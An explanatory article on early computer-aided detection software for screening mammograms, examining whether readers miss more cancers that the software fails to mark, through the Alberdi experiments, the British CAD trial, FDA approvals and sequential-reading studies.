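# How well mammogram readers detected cancers that early computer-aided detection failed to mark

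## How early computer aids marked mammograms, and what counts as a missed cancer

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image. The first commercial programs for breast cancer screening came into use in the United States in 1998. They analysed X-ray images of the breast (mammograms) and placed small marks, or prompts, wherever the image resembled a possible cancer. A radiologist then looked at the marked places and decided what to do about them. These early programs ("CAD" from here on) predate deep learning. They marked most cancers but not all. Since the early 2000s, researchers have disagreed about whether readers find fewer of the unmarked cancers with the software than without it.

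### The mammogram and the recall decision

Screening programmes offer mammograms at regular intervals to women who have no symptoms. Each examination normally produces four images, two views of each breast, because tissue that hides a tumour from one angle may not hide it from another. A reader examines the images and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In the United States the reader is a radiologist. In Britain some radiographers and breast clinicians also read mammograms. Taylor, Champness and colleagues recruited 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians for the main British trial of computer-aided detection, reported in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity of screening* (2005).

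Fewer than one in a hundred screened women has cancer, and most of the women whom readers recall for more tests do not have it. Researchers therefore measure both a reader's sensitivity, which is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, and specificity, which is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall. A reader can raise sensitivity just by recalling more women, so neither figure means much without the other. If the reader fails to recall a woman who has cancer, it usually goes undetected until she notices a symptom or returns for her next screen, three years later in Britain and often one year later in the United States. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next screen is due.

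*Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) describes double reading as common practice in Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme: two people read each mammogram, and the final decision often comes from a group discussion. In the United States, one radiologist usually decides alone.

This affected what each country wanted from CAD. For American radiologists, it offered a second look that no one else would provide. In Britain, it might reduce the need for a second radiologist. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) explain in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* that the British trial was meant to show whether a less qualified reader with CAD, especially a radiographer, could replace the radiologist who acts as second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided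 detection for screening mammography*, a later randomised trial, compared one reader using CAD with two readers. Having two readers could also limit any harm from CAD, because if a missing prompt leads one reader to pass over a cancer, the other may still catch it.

### How ImageChecker placed its prompts

Much of the research concerns a single product, ImageChecker, developed by the Californian company R2 Technology. Mammograms in the 1990s were on film, so clinic staff first had to scan them. The software then searched the digital copy for calcifications and masses. Calcifications are tiny deposits of calcium that show up as bright specks, and a tight cluster of them can be an early sign of cancer. Masses are lumps of denser tissue. Where a pattern scored above a set threshold, ImageChecker placed a prompt on a reduced copy of the mammogram. In a later version, the prompt was a triangle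 for calcifications and an asterisk for a mass. Readers in the British trial had the films on a lit viewer and the prompts on a paper printout. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes a typical procedure in which the reader interpreted the films as usual, then looked at the prompts and revised the first assessment if there was reason to.

With a lower threshold, the software catches more cancers but also marks more harmless tissue. In one evaluation, ImageChecker's sensitivity (for a machine, the share of cancers it correctly prompts) was as high as 90%, but it made an average of 2.06 prompts per case.

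At an average of 2.06 prompts per case, CAD would place about 2,060 prompts when screening 1,000 women. If five of those women had cancer, then even if CAD marked every cancer in both views, only ten prompts would lie on a cancer and the other 2,050 or so would be false. Nearly all prompts would still be false if the program produced half as many, because cancer is so rare among screened women. Readers in the British trial attributed many of the false prompts to image artefacts, noise or obviously benign tissue. False prompts were also widespread, and only 23% to 41% of the normal cases across the trial's three sets of mammograms had none.

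A tool with this record can still be useful if readers use it for the right job. A reader can miss a cancer by never noticing it, or by noticing it and judging it harmless, and CAD's makers designed it to help with cancers that go unnoticed. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker, its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998) gave the device's purpose as "minimizing observational oversights" after the initial reading was complete. A prompt on an overlooked spot sends the reader back to look, and the reader can dismiss a false prompt with little more than a glance. A prompt adds much less when the reader has already examined a shadow and dismissed it, because CAD also marks so much harmless tissue.

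The device's label also warned users not to dismiss a suspicious finding just because the software had failed to mark it. Taylor and colleagues thought this restriction might help explain why they found no significant benefit from CAD, since readers could not use the prompts to help them make decisions. They thought the system's low specificity and rather poor detection of subtle cancers might also have contributed.

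### Approval and spread

R2 submitted its application in December 1997, and the FDA approved it on 26 June 1998. The approval covered analysing digitised films, according to Diagnostic Imaging's trade report *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998). Clinics were slow to buy the system, and in 2001 American radiologists still read fewer than 5% of screening mammograms with CAD.

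Medicare payments probably did a lot to change that. Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to cover CAD, and in 2002 the agency that runs Medicare raised the payment. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) uses Medicare billing data to trace the growth that followed. In 2004 radiologists used CAD on about 2.3 million of the 5.7 million screening mammograms in those data, or 39%. By 2008 they used it on 4.3 million of 5.8 million, or 74%. Private offices used it somewhat more than hospitals did (81% against 70%). Within a decade of approval, most older American women who went for screening had their mammograms read with CAD, generally by one radiologist.

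In Britain, Taylor and colleagues calculated that prompting would add to the cost of screening, and they did not think their results made a case for bringing CAD into the NHS programme.

### Two ways for CAD to miss a cancer

Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 paper distinguished two ways CAD can miss a cancer. It can place no prompts anywhere on the mammogram, which makes the case unmarked, or it can place prompts only away from the cancer, which makes the cancer incorrectly marked. Either way, the cancer is unprompted, meaning that no prompt lies on it. If at least one prompt does, CAD's output is correct for that case, however many false prompts there are.

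When CAD leaves a cancer case unmarked, the reader sees a blank printout, which is unusual enough to suggest that the case is normal. If CAD instead marks only the wrong places, the printout looks like most others, and any attention the prompts attract goes to harmless tissue. A study that combines the two kinds of miss may average a strong effect with a weak one, but separating them requires many cancers. CAD left only about 16 of the 60 cancers in the British trial unprompted, too few for Alberdi and colleagues to estimate how such misses affected readers. They therefore assembled a new set of 60 mammograms in which 20 of the 30 cancers were unprompted, 9 of them unmarked and 11 incorrectly marked.

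Incorrectly marked cancers are also hard to score. Most studies record only whether the reader recalled the woman, so a recall counts as a success even when the reader was worried about the wrong spot. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues checked several thousand of the trial's written reports to see what readers had marked. In about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer, the feature the reader found suspicious was not the cancer. The proportion was much the same with and without CAD. The woman still gets further tests, so the recall may well save her. But a false prompt can occasionally lead a reader to recall a woman with cancer by accident, and a count of recalls will then understate how often readers failed to see the tumour itself.

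CAD was more likely to leave a cancer unmarked if it appeared as a mass than if it appeared as calcifications. Calcifications are easier to detect because they are bright and sharp-edged and look like little else in the breast. *Computer-aided detection of amorphous calcifications* (2005) gives a range of 86% to 99% for CAD's sensitivity to malignant calcifications, although the paper is about a faint, indistinct type that people often overlook. Masses are harder to detect because overlapping normal tissue can imitate or hide them. At one setting of a later ImageChecker version, the expected sensitivity was about 98% for calcifications and 85% for masses.

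CAD had even more trouble with signs that are neither a lump nor a cluster of specks. In architectural distortion, the normal strands of tissue pucker or pull towards a point, often with no visible mass at the centre. *Computer-aided detection (CAD) in screening mammography* (Baker, Rosen and colleagues, 2003) tested two commercial systems on 45 areas of distortion that radiologists had identified. Jay Baker, the lead author, said in the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging that people overlook distortion more often than other signs and that CAD may be less help with it. Asymmetries, which are patches of dense tissue in one breast that the other lacks, are difficult for a similar reason. They are identified by comparing two images and may have no distinct shape.

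Whether a cancer counts as unprompted also depends on the software version, because a newer version might mark a cancer that an earlier one did not. In January 1999 the FDA approved an update, recorded as *P970058 S002* (1999), that placed far fewer extraneous marks and was modestly better at detecting masses. Alberdi and colleagues made sure to run their new mammograms through the same version of the algorithms that the British trial had used.

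### Omission loss

Psychologists who study automation use the term "error of omission" for a failure to act on a problem because an automated aid did not flag it. The term comes from research on pilots in simulated flights. In mammography the equivalent error is failing to recall a woman because CAD placed no prompt on her cancer. Nobody can observe that "because" in a single case, so researchers have to estimate it from a difference between groups of readings. For a given set of unprompted cancers:

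omission loss = readers' sensitivity without CAD − readers' sensitivity with CAD

The result is in percentage points. Zero means readers found as many of these cancers with CAD as without it. A negative figure would mean they found more with CAD, perhaps because checking the prompts made them look at the whole mammogram again.

To measure how missing prompts affect readers, detection rates with and without CAD have to come from the same cancers. Suppose that 100 women have cancer, and that CAD prompts 80 of the cancers and leaves 20 unprompted. Readers using CAD recall 72 of the 80 women with prompted cancers (90%) and 8 of the 20 with unprompted ones (40%). The missing prompts could have caused this 50-point gap, or the unprompted cancers could have been harder to see even without CAD. Distinguishing these explanations requires a reading of the same 20 mammograms without CAD.

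| Invented figures for the 20 unprompted cancers | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD | Omission loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 8 (40%) | 8 (40%) | 0 points |
| Clinic B | 8 (40%) | 12 (60%) | 20 points |

In Clinic A, the cancers were hard to see, and CAD did not affect whether readers detected them. In Clinic B, readers would have recalled four more women if they had not used CAD. The two clinics look identical if only the readings with CAD are compared.

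Clinic A is plausible because people and software tend to struggle with the same faint tumours. In the data from the British trial, Alberdi and colleagues found that readers working without CAD failed to recall 57% of the cancers that CAD did not mark, compared with 14% of those it did. These readers saw no CAD marks, so the missing marks cannot have caused the gap. Presumably, most of it arose because the unmarked cancers were harder to detect.

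The same team ran into the problem with their new set of mammograms. They had planned only to measure how often readers made mistakes when CAD did, so all 20 readers saw the prompts. The readers' average sensitivity was 52%, much lower than expected. CAD might have misled them, or the cancers might have been unusually hard to detect, even invisible on a mammogram. The team couldn't tell which from the experiment, so they had to recruit 19 other readers to read the same cases without CAD.

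When different people do the second reading, one group may be better than the other. The new readers had similar experience and qualifications, but the team could not assign people to the two conditions at random because the first experiment was already over. In the British trial, each reader instead saw every case twice, with the order randomised and at least a week between the two readings, though a reader may still remember a striking case.

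The omission loss also depends on which cancers are included. A tumour that is invisible on the mammogram goes unrecalled under both conditions, so including it raises the number of cancers without changing the difference in recalls. If five of Clinic B's 20 cancers were invisible, the four lost recalls would all have come from the other 15, and the omission loss among those 15 would be about 27 points instead of 20.

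## The case that a missing prompt costs cancers

Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Ayton, the City University London team that assembled the new set of 60 mammograms, used it to make an experimental case that missing prompts do harm. They argue that readers using CAD may take the absence of a prompt as reassurance and so pass over some cancers they would have recalled without CAD. Ayton is a psychologist, while the other three worked at the university's Centre for Software Reliability, and the team's approach came from engineering.

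### Reader and machine as one system

Reliability engineers predict how often a system will fail from how often its parts fail, and in what combinations. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this to mammography. The reader makes the final decision, so the system of reader plus CAD fails whenever the reader does not recall a woman with cancer. The chance of that depends on what CAD did:

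P(reader fails) = P(CAD prompts the cancer) × P(reader fails | CAD prompts it) + P(CAD misses the cancer) × P(reader fails | CAD misses it)

Strigini and colleagues gave an example with invented figures of a realistic size. Among difficult cancers, computer-aided detection (CAD) misses 41%. Readers miss 90% of the cancers CAD misses and 40% of those it prompts, or 60.5% overall. If CAD missed only a tenth as many, readers would miss 42.1%. Among easy cancers, readers miss 18% of those CAD misses and 14% of those it prompts, so the same tenfold improvement in CAD would lower their overall miss rate only from 14.3% to 14.0%. How many cancers readers miss therefore depends on the gap between their two miss rates as well as on how many cancers CAD misses.

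The designers of CAD had a simpler model in mind, in which the reader and the software each search the mammogram and a cancer goes unnoticed only if both overlook it. A missing prompt then can't do any harm, because the reader still notices everything he or she would have noticed alone. Strigini and colleagues rejected this model as too restrictive because it assumes that readers search and judge just as they would without CAD, and the researchers could not be sure of that. Much of the later disagreement about omission loss is over this assumption.

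They also warned that a gap between the two failure rates does not by itself prove that a missing prompt causes readers to miss cancers, since the cancers that CAD misses may also be harder for readers to detect.

### A test set that hid CAD's failures

The new set contained far more CAD failures than readers were used to. All 20 readers in the first experiment had taken part in the British trial and knew CAD as a sensitive tool. If they had realised that it was now missing two cancers in three, they might have discounted it or recalled more women to compensate. Alberdi and colleagues therefore built the set to look like a continuation of the trial.

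The mammograms came from R2's collection, which the company had used to train ImageChecker. A biopsy or a clear result at the next screening round had confirmed each diagnosis. The team made the set the same size as a trial set, with only slightly more cancers than the trial's maximum, hoping that readers would not notice the difference. It also kept the number of cancers that CAD marked in the right place close to the usual level, so that readers would see CAD succeed about as often as before.

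| | Each set in the British trial | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 60 | 60 |
| Cancers | 15 to 25 | 30 |
| Correctly marked cancers | 11 to 13 | 10 |
| Incorrectly marked cancers | 2 to 5 | 11 |
| Unmarked cancers | 1 to 2 | 9 |
| Unmarked normal cases | 6 to 11 | 18 |

Readers could have noticed that the new set differed from the trial sets, because blank printouts were far more common, at 27 of the 60 cases against 7 to 13 in a trial set. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but their figures for the normal cases conflict. In the text they say that CAD left 27% of the normal cases without a prompt, which is within the trial's range, but their breakdown of the set lists 18 of 30, or 60%. If the breakdown is right, a third of the blank printouts in the new set belonged to women with cancer. No trial set had more than two such women, so readers who had learned in the trial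 to trust a blank printout were at a disadvantage with the new set.

Readers got the same instructions as in the trial, which were to look at the films first and then the printout. They could choose recall, no recall, or one of two options in between for cases they wanted to discuss.

### What the two groups recalled

The 20 readers with CAD recalled 52% of the cancers, well below the 76% that readers using CAD averaged in the British trial. The 19 readers without CAD marked their findings on a blank diagram of the four views instead of a printout.

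| Cancers | Number | Recalled without CAD | Recalled with CAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 9 | 46% | 21% | 25 points |
| Incorrectly marked | 11 | 66% | 53% | 13 points |
| Correctly marked | 10 | 90% | 81% | 9 points |
| All | 30 | 68% | 52% | 16 points |

The average reader recalled about four of the nine unmarked cancers without CAD and about two with it. Across all 20 unprompted cancers, readers recalled 57% without CAD and 39% with it, an omission loss of about 18 percentage points. The differences were statistically significant for unmarked and for incorrectly marked cancers, but not for correctly marked ones.

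Readers with CAD agreed closely about most of the unmarked cancers. For one cancer, 16 of the 20 readers chose recall, and for each of seven others, at least 18 chose no recall. No reader with CAD recalled either of two cancers, but six of the 19 readers without CAD recalled one of them and four recalled the other.

Readers with CAD also raised fewer false alarms. They recalled 6% of the unmarked normal cases, compared with 12% for readers without it, and this difference was significant too. The team interpreted both results as a sign that a blank printout reassured readers, even when the woman had a cancer that CAD had failed to mark. In a conference abstract, *Automation bias in medical decision making*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) write that relying on a blank printout is arguably rational for normal cases, since a mammogram without prompts is nearly always normal, but that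 it can damage decisions about cancers that are hard to detect.

### Cancers that may have been invisible

Even the readers without CAD detected less than the roughly 80% of cancers that Alberdi and colleagues give as usual in practice, which suggested that the set contained some very hard cancers. Six of the most experienced readers from the second group looked at the 30 cancers again, this time knowing where each one was, and estimated how many of their colleagues would recall it. Their estimates correlated strongly with the actual recalls (0.84).

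For seven of the cancers, at least half the judges expected that almost no one would recall the woman. At least two judges described one of the seven as visible but difficult. The team classed the other six as probably occult, meaning not visible on a mammogram. CAD had left four of the six unmarked and incorrectly marked the other two.

With those six cancers excluded, overall sensitivity was 73% for readers without CAD and 61% for readers with it. Sensitivity was 54% and 33% for unmarked cancers, and 67% and 55% for incorrectly marked ones. All three differences remained statistically significant. Across the 14 remaining cancers that were unmarked or incorrectly marked, the drop in sensitivity with CAD works out to about 15 points.

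The six cancers may not have been invisible. The published averages imply that readers without CAD recalled them a little under half the time, but recalled only 12% to 13% of normal cases. Readers with CAD recalled the six less than 20% of the time. Readers were reacting to something on those films, either a faint sign of the cancer or a harmless feature elsewhere. If it was the cancer, dropping the six excluded some real losses in detection, and the first set of figures is the better guide.

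The reanalysis also leaves only five unmarked cancers, and two of them must have accounted for most of the recalls of unmarked cancers in the group with CAD. The gap is statistically significant, so chance variation between readings probably didn't produce it, but five cancers are too few to represent unmarked cancers in general.

### Whether the two groups were alike

A more serious weakness of the experiments is that different people read with and without CAD, and they were not assigned at random. If the 20 readers with CAD were simply less inclined to recall patients than the other 19, the design would not reveal it.

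The readers' qualifications don't suggest that the group without CAD was more skilled. The CAD group had 12 radiologists, seven radiographers and one breast clinician, while the other group had six radiologists, seven radiographers and six breast clinicians. If radiologists are better readers, this mix favoured the CAD group, though Taylor and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity between the types of reader in the British trial. Eleven of the 19 readers without CAD had also been in that trial, and Alberdi and colleagues had its data. They could have compared those 11 with the 20 readers in the CAD group on the same films when nobody had prompts, but they report no such comparison.

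Readers with CAD also recalled 9 points fewer of the correctly marked cancers. Missing prompts can't explain that gap, because each of these cancers had a prompt on it, so there is some reason to doubt that they fully explain the other gaps. If the 9 points reflect a general difference between the two groups, subtracting them from the other gaps gives a rough idea of what missing prompts might have added. The six doubtful cancers don't affect the 9 points, since none of them was correctly marked.

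| Cancers | Omission loss, all cancers | After subtracting 9 | Omission loss, six doubtful cancers removed | After subtracting 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 25 points | 16 points | 21 points | 12 points |
| Incorrectly marked | 13 points | 4 points | 12 points | 3 points |
| All unprompted | 18 points | 9 points | 15 points | 6 points |

After this correction, more than half the loss on unmarked cancers remains, but the loss on incorrectly marked cancers almost disappears. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that blank printouts cause readers to miss cancers than that misplaced prompts do.

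The 9-point correction may be too small. Prompts on the correctly marked cancers should have helped the readers who saw them, and if so, those readers would have been more than 9 points behind without the prompts. The correction may also be too large. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that people can do worse with a computer aid even where its advice is correct. For example, a reader who sees a true prompt among several obviously false ones may dismiss them all. In that case CAD caused some of the 9-point gap, and subtracting the whole gap hides part of the harm. The gap could also be due to chance, since it comes from only ten cancers, and then no correction would be needed.

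Taking the same 9 points off every category is also crude, because a group that is slower to recall women will lose few cancers where nearly every reader recalls, and more where readers are divided. Comparing odds allows for this. Readers without CAD recalled correctly marked cancers at odds of 9 to 1, and readers with CAD at odds of about 4.3 to 1, a little less than half. The same proportional drop in odds would lower recalls of unmarked cancers from 46% to 29%, and of incorrectly marked cancers from 66% to 48%. The actual figures with CAD were 21% and 53%. By this calculation, the general drop in recall would explain all of the loss on incorrectly marked cancers, and all but 8 points of the loss on unmarked ones (all but 3 without the six doubtful cancers).

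The normal cases fit the same pattern. Readers with CAD recalled 6% of the unmarked and 8% of the incorrectly marked normal cases, against 12% and 13% without CAD, again roughly half the odds. Readers with CAD were more reluctant to recall patients in general, whether or not CAD had marked the case, and their reluctance looks greater only for unmarked cancers.

How much the experiments show therefore depends on why the CAD group was reluctant to recall. If these 20 people were more cautious to begin with, much of the gap would have existed without CAD, and the true omission loss is small. If using CAD made them cautious, the whole gap counts as omission loss, even though much of it had little to do with whether a particular cancer had a prompt. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues conjecture something similar, that readers may be slower to recall when they know prompts are coming.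 These two experiments can't settle the question, because that would require the same people to read with and without CAD.

The team also did not report testing whether the gap was larger for unprompted cancers than for prompted ones, which is the comparison most important to its argument. It tested each category of cancer separately and found significant gaps in two of the three. With ten prompted cancers, a test comparing the gaps would have had little power.

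### Prevalence and expectations

Alberdi and colleagues anticipated the objection that half the women in their set had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in real screening, and they accept that this matters. They cite earlier research in which radiologists' judgements changed with how common disease was in the cases they read, and a study in which mammogram readers' accuracy in a test correlated poorly with their accuracy at work. But both groups in Alberdi and colleagues' study read the same 60 cases, so prevalence is unlikely to explain why one group recalled fewer cancers than the other.

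That is a good answer on whether a gap exists, but not on how big it would be in a clinic, because prevalence could also change how much readers rely on CAD. Someone who finds cancer in every second case has good reason to keep searching after a printout with no marks, while a reader in ordinary screening almost never has such a reason. The loss in a clinic may therefore be larger than in the artificial set.

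Other features of ordinary screening could have the opposite effect. In their 2005 overview, Alberdi and colleagues note that readers at work can consult earlier mammograms and medical records, often discuss cases with a colleague, and have longer to learn how the tool behaves. They conclude only that a behaviour found in a partly artificial setting is likely to occur in practice too, and do not offer their percentages as estimates for screening.

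The readers' expectations are harder to account for. They had learned in the trial that CAD marked most cancers, and nobody told them it would now miss most. The team concedes that this may have affected how readers approached the unmarked cancers, particularly the difficult ones. It also reports signs, from its analyses and informal conversations, that readers adjust to how many cancers they expect and how many they expect CAD to miss.

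A questionnaire after the first experiment suggests that the disguise worked on at least some readers. Ten of the 20 returned it. Eight of the ten thought the new set had no more cancers than the trial sets, and eight thought its cases were no harder. Four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, though the proportion had roughly doubled. Five said the prompts were more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting. Alberdi and colleagues treat this as a misperception, since CAD had correctly marked fewer cancers. But if 18 of the 30 normal cases had no prompts, those five readers were right that there were fewer distracting prompts.

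The questionnaire drew only ten replies, too few to show how many readers were fooled. For those who were, the experiment measured, as intended, how people treat a missing prompt when they believe that CAD rarely misses a cancer. Readers in a clinic believe much the same thing, with better reason, because nearly every blank printout they see belongs to a healthy woman. Readers who noticed the extra misses probably trusted the blank printouts less, which would have made the measured loss smaller.

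## The case that the prompts did no harm to detection

The people who designed CAD and the regulators who approved it had reason to expect that a missing prompt would never cause a reader to miss a cancer, because the reader was supposed to decide first. If radiologists read the films as usual, decide whether to recall the woman, and only then look at the prompts, the prompts can only add recalls. They would therefore still find every cancer they would have found without CAD.

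### Decide first, then look at the prompts

The FDA accepted this argument for at least one product, CADx Medical Systems' Second Look, a rival to ImageChecker. In its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002), the agency acknowledges that the device will leave some suspicious lesions unmarked, but concludes that "the potential for missed lesions is not increased over unaided screening mammography" when radiologists use the device as labelled. Under the instructions, radiologists read the films before the prompts, as is usual, and need not look again if there are no marks. They must base their decision on the mammogram and the clinical information, never on the printout.

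Prompts do no harm to detection if readers examine the films as carefully as they would without prompts, and if they keep their decision to recall a patient when the printout has no mark at the spot that concerned them.

CADx's clinical studies tested neither condition. To estimate the benefit, the company collected mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal or benign within the two years before a cancer diagnosis. Three radiologists reread them without CAD, and at least one of the three picked out the later cancer in 177 cases. Second Look marked 62.7% of these. The company then weighted each marked cancer by the share of the panel that had picked it out, which left about 80 cancers that readers would have caught with a prompt. It divided these by 306, the largest possible number of missed cancers that were visible in hindsight, to get a reduction in missed cancers of at least 26.2%.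 The company counted cancers gained but not cancers lost, and nobody in this study read a cancer with the prompts in view. R2 won a similar claim for ImageChecker, a reduction of at least 33.6%, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 beefs up software, workflow capabilities* (2002).

In CADx's other main study, ten radiologists did use the prompts. They read 3,946 screening mammograms, first without Second Look and then with it. They recommended further work-up for 657 cases before seeing the prompts and for 20 more afterwards. The study was about false alarms, and its results do not include a count of cancers.

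The radiologists' first readings in the study may not have been typical of their usual practice. Before seeing any prompts, they recommended work-up in 16.6% of cases, compared with 13.3% in the preceding months. The FDA attributed the difference to the natural variability of reading. That may be right, but the confidence intervals did not overlap, and people may well behave differently when they know their decisions are being recorded. Alberdi and colleagues had conjectured that readers hold back when they know prompts are coming, but these readers recommended work-up more often.

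Evidence on MammoReader, another rival product, also supports this case. Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*, a device-database page that reproduces the FDA's summary for MammoReader, describes a test in which ten radiologists made 1,500 readings with the software and 1,500 without it. They recalled 18.1% of cases with it and 15.1% without. The false prompts could account for all the extra recalls, so the test provides little evidence about unprompted cancers, but it shows no sign of a general reluctance to recall. The FDA's summary gives no assurance about missed lesions; it lists unmarked lesions as an indirect risk and relies on warnings to the user.

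### The British trial

The British trial was a better test because the same people read its cases with and without CAD, so it could have shown a loss in detection as easily as a gain.

Taylor and colleagues ran their first study at five English screening centres between January 2001 and July 2002. Fifty readers, trained beforehand on CAD, read 180 cases, of which 60 were cancers. Screening had detected 40 of these, and the other 20 were interval cancers that the original reader had missed. The 95% confidence interval for the readers' sensitivity was 76% to 80% both with and without CAD. For specificity, it was 81% to 86% without CAD and 81% to 87% with it.

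Splitting the readers by profession made little difference. The interval for radiologists was 75% to 81% without CAD and 76% to 81% with it. For radiographers it was 71% to 81% without CAD and 69% to 79% with it, a drop of about two points that chance could easily produce.

A loss as large as the one in Alberdi and colleagues' experiments would probably have shown up in this result. CAD left about 16 of the 60 cancers unprompted. If readers had lost 18 percentage points of sensitivity on those, as in the experiments, each would have recalled about three fewer of them on average, and overall sensitivity would have fallen by almost five points. It did not fall, so the prompts would have had to make up the difference by adding about three recalls among the other 44 cancers. Readers without CAD missed only about 14% of those, or roughly six, so the prompts would have had to get nearly half of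 the missed cancers recalled. That seems unlikely, because readers dismiss most prompts.

The trial could much more easily have missed a smaller loss. With a loss of five points, each reader would miss less than one additional cancer, and the prompts could offset this on average by helping readers detect about one in eight of the prompted cancers they would otherwise have missed. So, at least for the cancers it included, the trial is good evidence against a loss as large as the one in the experiments, but weak evidence against a modest one. Alberdi later reanalysed the readers' written reports and found both helpful and harmful effects, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*.

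Taylor and colleagues designed their second study to give CAD its best chance. Between September 2002 and April 2003, 35 readers read 120 cases, including 44 cancers that film readers had previously missed. When choosing cancers, the team preferred those that CAD had prompted.

| British trial, second study | Without CAD | With CAD | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 78% | 81% | −0.3 to 6.4 points |
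| Specificity | 86% | 87% | −0.3 to 3.4 points |

The gain in sensitivity, a little over one extra cancer per reader, fell just short of statistical significance. The team had picked the 44 cancers in the set partly because CAD could detect them. So few were unprompted that the study had little chance of showing a drop in detection caused by missing prompts.

Alberdi and colleagues' experiments had a puzzling result. Readers with CAD recalled nine percentage points fewer of the cancers that CAD had marked correctly. But in Taylor and colleagues' second study, where most of the cancers had a correct prompt, readers recalled slightly more of them with CAD. The CAD group in the experiments also recalled healthy women at roughly half the odds of the group without it. If CAD made readers generally more cautious about recalling women, specificity should have risen in the two British studies, where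 the same people read with and without prompts, but neither found more than a trivial change. More likely, the 20 people who read with CAD in the experiments were already more cautious than the 19 who read without it. If so, the raw gap of 18 points overstates the harm.

Taylor and colleagues cautioned that readers might make better use of the prompts with more time to get used to them, and that prompts might have an effect in routine use that an experiment cannot detect. They were thinking of benefits the experiment might have missed, but the caveat applies equally to harm. A radiologist who has seen thousands of blank printouts has had more opportunity to start relying on them than someone who has read 180 test cases.

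### Digital mammograms and changed decisions

The results still looked much the same as clinics replaced film with digital images. *Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) used images from the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST), which recruited women between 2001 and 2003. Fourteen radiologists read 300 cases with and without one commercial CAD system, and another 15 read a different 300 with and without a second system. Half the cases in each set were cancers.

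The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without cancer. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. For both systems, the area was 0.71 without CAD and 0.72 with CAD, and neither that change nor the changes in sensitivity and specificity were statistically significant. Health Imaging's *Evaluating CAD* noted some improvement. But the radiologists rarely changed their decisions after seeing the prompts, and few became more sensitive, even though the researchers thought there was room for improvement (Yee, 2014, *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*).

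Cole and colleagues describe the result in terms of changed decisions, so the radiologists apparently rated each case first without CAD and then with the prompts. If so, the result supports one of the two conditions behind the FDA's claim. Readers who had decided to recall a woman seldom reversed that decision because CAD had left the spot unmarked. The result cannot support the other condition, since the readers already knew during their first ratings that prompts would follow. If that knowledge made them search less thoroughly, it would have made both ratings equally worse.

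### Sequential reading in real screening

Many of the encouraging results for CAD came from sequential reading in ordinary clinics. The radiologist records a decision, looks at the prompts, and then records a second decision about the same woman. The method is cheap, and because it compares each reader's second decision with the one made a minute earlier, it removes the differences between groups of readers that complicate Alberdi and colleagues' experiments. It also exactly follows the procedure in the CAD labelling.

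*Screening mammograms* (Morton, Whaley and colleagues, 2006) reports a large example from the Mayo Clinic in the United States, where radiologists read 21,349 mammograms from 18,096 women. Before looking at the prompts, they recalled 2,101 patients, of whom 105 had cancer. The prompts led them to recall another 199, of whom eight had cancer. CAD had correctly marked 86 of the 113 cancers. Morton and colleagues concluded that CAD improved detection by 7.6% with an acceptable rise in recalls.

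We can use these totals to work out whether readers detected the unprompted cancers. The eight cancers detected late were presumably all prompted, since prompts are what make readers look again.

| Cancers at the Mayo Clinic | Prompted | Unprompted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found before the reader saw the prompts | 78 | 27 | 105 |
| Found only after the reader saw the prompts | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Not found at all | not counted | not counted | unknown |

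On these figures, radiologists using CAD found all 27 cancers that CAD did not mark, a sensitivity of 100%. In the British trial, readers working without CAD missed many of the cancers that CAD had not marked. The Mayo radiologists were surely not that much better than the British readers. They scored 100% because of how the study counted cancers, which is easiest to see by following one woman through it.

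Suppose a woman has a cancer that CAD will not prompt. The radiologist knows the prompts are coming, searches a little less carefully than usual, and overlooks it. None of the prompts draws his attention to the cancer, so he does not recall her. She therefore has no biopsy and no diagnosis, and her cancer is missing from both the number detected and the total of 113. The cancer may be found a year later, as an interval cancer or at her next screen, but after the study's count has ended.

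Her cancer is also missing from the baseline, which is a bigger problem for the comparison. The study treats the 105 cancers found before the prompts as the number that radiologists would find without CAD, but those radiologists were already working with CAD. If they would have found 110 in a clinic that had never used the software, the true benefit is three cancers. If they would have found 115, CAD caused a net loss of two. The study reports a benefit of eight in either case.

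The other kind of harm, in which a reader withdraws a recall because CAD left the spot unmarked, does not appear in the results either. At the Mayo Clinic, the 2,300 recalls after CAD were the 2,101 from the first reading plus 199 additions. In the Second Look study, the 677 work-ups were likewise 657 from the first reading plus 20 additions. Either no reader withdrew a recall, as the label requires, or the studies kept every first-reading recall regardless of what the reader thought afterwards. In both cases, the total after CAD could not be lower than the total from the first reading.

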